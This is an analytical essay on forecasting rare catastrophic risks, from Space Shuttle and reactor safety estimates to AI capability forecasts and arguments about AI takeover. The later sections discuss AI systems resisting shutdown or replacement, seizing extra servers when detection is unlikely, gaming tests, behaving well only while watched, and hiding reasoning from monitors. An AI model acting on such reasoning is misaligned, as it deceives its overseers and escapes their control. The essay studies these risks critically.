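The Brier score is a poor way to compare forecasts of very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 in 100 scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 1 in 100,000 scores almost zero, so the scores barely differ even though the forecasts differ a thousandfold. Estimates of the risk of failure for NASA's Space Shuttle differed by this much.

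### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. Feynman noted that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

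NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011, and lost *Challenger* and then *Columbia*, in 2003.

| Estimate per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% | 0.0146 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | about 1 in a million | 0.0148 |

The two estimates have almost equal Brier scores, but exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under management's. For rare harms, analysts learn much more from comparing how probable the observed events are under each estimate than from comparing Brier scores.

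The observed rate of loss was 1 in 68, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 19. That is consistent with the estimate of 1 in 100 but does not show that it was exactly right. NASA also redesigned the boosters after 1986, so the 135 flights were not repeated trials of one machine. The two losses had different causes. Hot gas leaked through a booster joint on *Challenger*, and insulating foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing at launch. Engineers could therefore have estimated the total risk correctly without foreseeing both causes.

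#### Evidence that existed before the accident

NASA could have doubted the lower figure without waiting for 135 flights, because a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100. He doubled the rate for the shuttle because each one had two such boosters. NASA officials objected that the record came from uncrewed rockets.

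Damage to the seals in the booster joints had also been a warning. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber rings, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. Officials had counted the safe return of these flights as evidence of safety, but the flights were near misses whose cause they did not understand.

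They also changed what counted as a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration treats a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Feynman found that after cracks appeared in the blades of the shuttle's fuel pumps, some people at NASA argued that only a complete fracture should count. By that definition, no engine had failed. An analyst can prevent such reinterpretation by writing down before a test which results would count against the estimate.

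The estimates for the main engines are a reason not to simply trust engineers over managers. Engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, management at 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle. If the estimates refer to losing the vehicle, the chance of that record would be 13 per cent at a failure rate of 1.5 in 100, 64 per cent at 1 in 300 and 99 per cent at 1 in 10,000. The consultant was probably too pessimistic, but there were too few flights to tell which of the lower estimates was closest.

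### The Reactor Safety Study

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. After critics attacked its calculations, the NRC commissioned an outside review. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the method was sound but that the error bounds on the probabilities were in general "greatly understated".

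They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The study had treated common causes of failure inadequately and had probably missed some accident sequences, which would make the figures too low. But it had also used cautious values for uncertain inputs and left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which would make them too high. Lewis gave the same explanation on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and agreed that the findings might be right but that no one could tell.

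The nuclear industry's researchers disputed how far the uncertainty was understated. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, Science Applications, Inc. judged that the study's average figure was most likely 12 times too high, and at most about 4 times too low. It also judged that the error bars were 13 times too small, which seems to support Lewis on the main point. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article that compared the predictions with the operating record of reactors, cites a milder conclusion from an industry report, that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily greatly.

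In January 1979, the NRC (1979) supported wider use of the method in regulation. But it said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, in a passage quoted by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International.

#### What Three Mile Island tested

Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Wellock notes that the study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

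The accident fitted the overall figure less well. American commercial reactors had run for very roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 implied about a 2 per cent chance of at least one meltdown. The chance would have been about 1 in 600 if the true rate had been 12 times lower, as Science Applications thought most likely, and about 8 per cent if it had been 4 times higher. One accident can't establish a rate, but this one made it hard to believe that the study was far too pessimistic. It also weakened one reason for believing that, because the operators' improvisation had made matters worse.

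The study was therefore better at identifying and ranking accidents than at calculating their total probability. Lewis and colleagues had advised the NRC to use the method in much this way, directing research and inspection towards the largest contributors and generally not calculating absolute probabilities without adequate data.

Regulators returned to the method after the accident. By 1982, according to Wellock, the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and setting inspection priorities. In 1989, the NRC published a draft study of severe accidents at five plants that updated and extended the work of the 1970s. The NRC also changed how it expressed uncertainty and how outsiders could examine the estimates. The new study used formal expert elicitation and gave ranges of uncertainty alongside its results, and the commission ordered a peer review of it.

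### Forecasts of AI capabilities

The record for AI is much shorter, and most of it concerns what systems can do. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the attack code for a major worm. In the survey's first wave, in July and August 2025, the median expert said 2032 and the median superforecaster said 2030. The report's summary gives 2031 and 2029, with no wave specified. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative.

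Halstead and Righetti's main evidence is a comparison of two Anthropic models on the same flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working attack code twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced it 181 times. But they do not think AI has reached the level in their question. None of the attacks Anthropic reported has all the features a major worm would need. The closest one needs no action by the victim and gives full control of the machine, but it works only on an operating system that runs a small fraction of servers. Anthropic's own experts also got these results with large computing budgets, while the question concerns moderately skilled people. Measuring exactly how wrong the forecasts were would require a trial with such people.

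Outsiders can observe one intermediate step in the risk model behind the survey, the appearance of powerful attack code in real attacks. In a preliminary search, Halstead and Righetti found four cases from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025 alone. If the rate had not changed, the chance of at least five of the nine cases falling in the final year would be about 1 in 100. The increase may reflect more attacks or better detection. All nine came from states or commercial spyware companies, which fits the model's assumption that lone hackers can't yet write such code. A single confirmed case from a lone hacker would be strong evidence against that assumption.

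The same respondents' forecasts of a worm causing $10 billion in damage in 2026 are nearly useless as a test. One set assumed no further progress in AI and the other assumed that AI had reached the level in the question, and neither assumption matches what happened. Even without those conditions, a year with no such worm would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' 5 per cent over the experts' 12 per cent. The evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 39 such years in a row.

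Other forecasters have also expected AI progress to be slower than it was. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on epidemics, most experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists an 8.6 per cent chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. The two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the specialists 24.6 per cent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would miss on all four, so these mistakes are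 not independent.

The virology result directly affects an estimate of harm, because the experts had judged a human-caused epidemic five times as likely if AI passed that test. Taken literally, their estimate should have risen by that much when they learned the result. But a test that AI passes years early may also be a worse sign of practical ability than they had assumed. The institute would have to ask them again to find out whether they raised their estimate or gave the test less weight.

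### Harms that came later than forecast, or not at all

Forecasts of what people would achieve with AI have sometimes been too high. The organisers of the laboratory trial of novices expected AI to more than double the share who completed the core tasks. Far fewer people than expected completed them in either group, and AI made no clear difference. Forecasters therefore underestimated test scores but overestimated success in the laboratory, which suggests that they misjudged how the two are linked. Correcting only for the underestimated test scores, by assuming that every capability will arrive earlier, would make an estimate of harm too high.

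Two predictions of damage from AI-generated content also looked too alarming, at least at first. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of concerns about malicious use. When it released the model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI could mass-produce it in a year of many elections. That December, Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections.

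Neither case clearly shows that the prediction was wrong. Meta's figure excludes anything its fact-checkers never saw and does not measure whether false content changed votes. The survey gave a ranking but no probability, so nobody can score it. Warnings can also prevent the harms they describe, because companies and governments act on them. An analyst can therefore record two forecasts, one with the planned safeguards and one without. If the safeguards are put in place and the harm does not occur, that outcome tests only the forecast that assumed the safeguards.

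Forecasts that underestimated AI are easier to notice than forecasts of harms that never happened. A benchmark result has a date and a score, and the developer usually announces it. When a predicted harm doesn't happen, no one announces it, and forecasters rarely withdraw the prediction. A collection of famous misses will therefore include too many forecasts that underestimated AI. A fair record would need to include every forecast in a set chosen before anyone knew the results.

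### When to revise an estimate and who should check it

The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they broadly agreed that new evidence should trigger updates and that fixed dates alone are not enough. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result or the failure of a central assumption. A yearly review could come months too late after a major release, or waste effort when nothing has changed. Halstead and Righetti, for example, ran the second wave of their survey partly because Anthropic had reported that attackers had misused its models.

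Analysts need to write down each assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it, so that they can see which estimates to revisit when news arrives. The hospitals could also set numerical triggers. If they expect 42 dangerous answers a month, they might investigate any month with more than 55. Chance would cause a false alarm in roughly one month in 50, but a doubling of the error rate would almost certainly exceed the trigger.

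Some checks don't require data on outcomes. Analysts can test whether the result stays stable when they vary the inputs, and whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the figures. Jackson and colleagues recommend Shapley values for the second test. These divide a result among the inputs according to how much each one changes it, averaged over every order in which an analyst could add them. Stability shows that a result doesn't depend heavily on one expert's guess, but a stable model can still be wrong, for example if it omits a common cause.

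Outsiders are more likely to notice such an omission and have less reason to overlook it. Wellock recounts that some officials who backed the *Reactor Safety Study* wanted to prove reactors safe, and that the team presented its low probabilities more confidently than the data justified. At the workshop, some participants argued that AI developers should have to build at least the baseline risk models, which independent evaluators would then challenge or extend with their own information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer's work.

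Independent review is of little use if the reviewers can't follow the calculation. Lewis and colleagues found the reactor study so hard to trace that peer review suffered, and the NRC noted that the study's authors had sometimes ignored or evaded cogent criticism. Publishing AI risk models in full poses another problem, because a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. Workshop participants therefore favoured publishing the general findings and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have a remedy, and a neutral body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation. Without such arrangements, companies have the most reason to keep quiet about near misses, which are the events that would test an estimate soonest.

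## How general arguments about AI risk compare

The hospitals can check a forecast of dosing errors against a month of records, but no records yet exist that could confirm or refute a forecast that AI will take control from humanity or kill everyone. People who discuss those outcomes therefore rely mostly on general arguments, which start from broad premises about advanced AI. One influential argument concerns what almost any capable system would have reason to do, and another concerns how systems acquire their goals.

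### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that a system with a harmless goal could still do harm. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire energy, materials and computers, because they would help it play more or better, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people as it does so. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

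One premise of the argument is that the system chooses actions by their expected results. Omohundro defended this premise with a theorem from economics. An agent either acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some consistent measure of success, or others can exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find and remove such weaknesses in themselves.

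*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make an AI system benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as software that can copy itself and so has less reason to protect any one copy, or an agent that changes its goals to win the trust of others. In a 2014 book, he concluded that existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, was the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence.

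Critics dispute several premises. Chess programs have long been able to beat the best human players, but none has resisted being switched off, because they calculate only moves on the board. The argument therefore applies only to systems that also plan in the wider world and understand their own place in it. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show how likely bad goals are in systems that companies train to be useful.

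The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow used decision theory to examine an agent whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and keep more options open later. He found no general tendency to favour survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that these results support Bostrom's conclusion only weakly at best. But training does not produce desires at random, so the results don't settle how a trained system would behave, and Gallow calls for more empirical work.

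The dispute depends on how likely an agent is to be caught taking extra resources, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing its task, and taking over extra servers would raise this to 95 per cent if nobody noticed. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone notices and shuts the agent down, attempting the takeover lowers its chance of success to 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. If the chance of discovery is only 2 per cent, the attempt raises its chance of success to 93 per cent. The argument is therefore weaker where people monitor the agent well, and stronger for very advanced systems than for present ones, because a more capable agent would presumably be better at avoiding discovery.

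### Why training may not produce the intended goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the second argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it, and several different goals could lead to the same good scores. For example, a developer might reward an agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. An agent that aims to write good programs and an agent that aims to pass tests will earn the same rewards as long as only good programs pass, but they will behave differently once they can alter the tests.

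Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food. Those people's descendants now make sweeteners that have the taste without the energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system built with anything like present methods to pursue aims that nobody chose, and to kill everyone as a result.

This conclusion holds only if the intended and actual goals differ greatly and developers miss the difference until the system is too powerful to correct. Both premises are disputable. Unlike evolution, which had no foresight, developers can test a model, retrain it and decide not to release it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers it plausible that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training would remove much of it. He also expects a system's goals to be hard to control,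 because developers can measure its behaviour but can't directly choose or understand its objectives.

The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for the first part of the argument, because OpenAI found that some training tasks had rewarded models for probing their surroundings. But an unwanted habit falls far short of a hidden long-term goal, and the incident gives little reason to think the agents had such a goal.

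### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calculated how likely it is that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what gaining power would let them do. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

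| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
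| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The format resembles a risk model, but all six figures are personal degrees of belief. Carlsmith called them unstable and said that his overall estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. Because the six figures are multiplied, differences in them compound quickly. His have a geometric mean of 61 per cent, and someone who gave every premise 86 per cent would get a product of 40 per cent.

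In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but the notes he added to the report give only the new total. He could have reached it by raising the third and fifth premises from 40 to 57 per cent, or by changing several others. A critic would need to know which premises he changed.

#### Too many steps or too good a story

One objection is that long calculations of this kind make a risk look too small. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 80 per cent can't get a total above 51 per cent with three premises, 26 per cent with six or 7 per cent with twelve, even if all three versions describe the same events. When judging a later premise, people may also fail to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true, and so treat related premises as unrelated. The catastrophe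 could also happen even if some of the six premises are false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regarded his product as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

The opposite objection is that a vivid chain of events seems more likely than it is. In a 1983 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave that combination a higher probability than others gave to a break from any cause. Both groups can't be right, because adding details to a story can't make it more likely. Carlsmith had a related doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go".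 He thought that such visions of the future generally turn out to be wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the argument with were already worried about AI.

The two errors push in opposite directions, but nobody knows whether they cancel out. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. The close match with his six-premise estimate is weak evidence of consistency, because he said he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better check would be to get estimates for the three premises from people who had never seen the longer version.

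In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates raises a different problem, which is that the average risk can be much higher than the typical one if each step's probability could be anywhere in a wide range. His best estimate of the risk is about 1.6 per cent, and he argues that the risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. Suppose two steps each have a probability of either 5 or 75 per cent, and an analyst considers both values equally likely. The product is 0.25 per cent in a quarter of cases, 3.75 per cent in half of them and 56 per cent in the remaining quarter. The median is 3.75 per cent, but the mean is 16 per cent. As with the damage from worms, the median describes a typical case, but somebody deciding whether to take the risk needs the mean.

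### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Most public estimates come without a list of premises. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects figures for "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk around 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10 to 25 per cent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent, but also said that anybody giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

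In the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They reissued the essay in October 2026 with a new preface, in which they write that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024 and do not come from "a validated model or method". They object only to using existential risk estimates to set policy. They support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs.

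Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past experience with similar cases, called a reference class. A car insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither provides any information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

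The second is a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how their frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often impacts far larger than any they have seen will happen. Nobody has a comparable law for technical progress or for how governments will react to it.

The third is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If they answer different sets of questions, it would take on the order of a trillion questions for Brier scores to show reliably that the first is better.

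Most of that figure comes from chance differences between the two sets of questions, so it makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1 per cent. An organisation could conceivably collect 800 such questions. But success on them would show skill with unlikely events of familiar kinds, such as coups or bank failures, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this skill carries over to AI and extinction.

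Disagreement among careful forecasters supports their case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her figure was only 15 per cent.

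#### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Governments have to act on some judgement about the risk. Carlsmith writes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even when they make no explicit forecast. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion a year and would remove a tenth of the yearly risk of human extinction. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, then preventing 8 billion deaths is worth $80,000 trillion, and the precaution passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if the yearly risk is above about 1 in 800,000. A government that rejects it on cost-benefit grounds is betting that the risk is lower, or that the precaution wouldn't work.

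Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of calculation dangerous, because the stakes are so large that it could justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. The example also assumes that everyone knows the precaution helps. If it might instead increase the risk, for example by driving development into secret military projects, then the size of the stakes is no longer a reason to prefer either choice. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied under the essay that policies should also work well if the risk is high, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the danger if nobody can estimate it.

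Another reply is that unprecedented harms provide no data until it is too late. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as a reason to think about the problem, but not to trust a numerical estimate. The lack of data can't show whether the probability is 10 per cent or 1 in a million. But it does mean a government can't treat the absence of past disasters as strong evidence of safety.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities. According to a summary posted under it, they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with this for forecasts of technical milestones. A good record on such forecasts would help to test the early premises of an argument like Carlsmith's, but it would be much less relevant to his fifth premise, that humanity would fail to regain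 control.

#### Separating ignorance from chance

Part of the difficulty is that a single probability combines evidence with ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, the person might put the probability of rolling a star at 1 in 3. But the die could have anywhere from one to four stars, so the probability could be as low as 1 in 6 or as high as 4 in 6. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the higher one Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

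One proposal is to describe the risk of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: how certain someone is that it will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. Two experts who both say "25 per cent" could give very different values for these three numbers.

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
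| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Policymakers could reasonably respond to the second expert by paying for research, but research would do little to change the first expert's mind. The three numbers make it clearer how little an expert knows, but they are still judgements, and a gap from 0.001 to 0.997 is too wide to settle whether to allow a particular release.

### Comparing the approaches

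Estimates of specific pathways are easier to refute than general arguments, because analysts can check at least some of the steps against records. Omohundro's argument includes no date or frequency, and a supporter can explain any well-behaved system by saying that it is not advanced enough or that its developers counteracted the drives he describes. Still, the premise that more capable systems will resist shutdown would look weaker if several generations of increasingly capable agents accepted it as readily as earlier ones, including when they appeared to believe that nobody was watching.

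Carlsmith's calculation is in between. Its premises describe events that people could observe before 2070, and each observation would change the probability of catastrophe by a known amount. If the first four premises came true, his figures would put the probability at 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 per cent. If the systems he describes turned out to be impossible to build by then, the probability would be close to zero. But several premises are vague enough for people to disagree about whether they have come true, and Carlsmith warns that he did not word them precisely enough for a prediction market.

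Pathway estimates are also more useful for choosing between remedies, as when the hospitals compared two automatic checks. General arguments are better for identifying remedies that might fail. Omohundro thought a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, which is a good reason not to rely on an off switch alone. But his argument can't be used to calculate how much a particular barrier would help. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which makes sense if nearly every way of building it ends in disaster, but much less sense if careful developers would usually avoid one.

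A single probability of doom is even less helpful for this purpose, because it rarely comes with a baseline. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the chance of an asteroid killing everyone depends on whether anyone would try to deflect it. A baseline is harder to define for AI, because companies already try to make their products controllable to sell them. Carlsmith's 5 per cent allows for such efforts, laws and public reactions to early accidents, so it is not the risk if nobody acts. Subtracting it from another person's figure does not show what a policy would achieve.

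General arguments have the clearest advantage over specific estimates when a pathway is unknown, because no list of estimates can include it. Someone who accepts Omohundro's premises can expect an agent to gain power without knowing how, just as a novice can expect to lose to a chess champion without predicting the moves. But this only supports the claim that some route exists, and people may be able to shut an AI down, which has no equivalent in chess. Carlsmith lists possible routes, including hacking, earning money and persuading people to help, and stresses that a system could fail at each. It might need factories that it can't hide, or face defenders with good AI of their own. Analysts could estimate each route separately.

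### Using general arguments to design experiments

Steinhardt (2022), in *More Is Different for AI*, contrasts an "Engineering" approach, which starts with problems in existing systems, with a "Philosophy" approach, which starts with thought experiments about very advanced ones. Supporters of both approaches worry about systems with the wrong objectives, though engineers point to social media recommendations and those who take the philosophical approach point to arguments like Bostrom's. They differ more over a driverless car that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers see this as a central safety problem, while people who take the philosophical approach may expect more data to fix it and worry instead about tasks for which humans could never provide the right answers.

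Steinhardt thinks that most machine-learning researchers underrate the philosophical approach and that its followers underrate data. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he defends thought experiments by arguing that growth in scale has repeatedly changed what AI systems are like. For example, researchers had discussed machine learning since the 1950s, and it became a dominant approach in the 1980s and 1990s. Some future failures might therefore be absent from every existing system and then appear too quickly for people to wait and see. He also argues that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about later ones. The history partly supports both views, since researchers learned about these changes by observing systems, but often only after the changes had happened.

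A general argument can supply the hypothesis for such an experiment. If instrumental convergence explains why a model resists replacement, the resistance should depend on whether replacement threatens its goal. Researchers could give a model a task and tell it that a new version will replace it. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, they would say that the new version will continue the task, and in the other half that it will abandon the task. If the model interfered with the replacement in 5 per cent of runs when the task would continue and 40 per cent when it wouldn't, that would support the hypothesis. If it interfered in 40 per cent of both, some other cause would be more likely, such as imitation of stories in its training data about machines that fear death. Anthropic's blackmail experiments, which varied the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately, are an early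 version of this approach.

Even when a study's result is clear, estimating harm from it requires several other numbers that are unknown. Lohn describes a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Suppose leaders consulted AI in 1 in 10 real crises and followed such a recommendation 1 time in 100. AI advice would then lead to nuclear use in about 0.1 per cent of crises. If they consulted it in half of crises and followed the recommendation 1 time in 5, the figure would be 9.5 per cent. More simulations would make the 95 per cent more precise but wouldn't narrow the hundredfold gap between these two estimates. The study also simulated a world of two rival powers, modelled on the years around 1960, so the 95 per cent might not apply today.

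The inference is weakest for the outcome that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release because an attempt to gain power would probably fail. Such a system would pass any number of tests in which it expected an attempt to fail, so the rule of three would give a low upper bound that does not apply when the system expects to succeed. Researchers can test for the abilities this strategy requires, such as telling a test from real use, planning over long periods and hiding reasoning from monitors. A model that clearly lacks one of them can't carry out the strategy, whatever its goals. If a model has all of them, its good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence of what it would do with a real chance of success.
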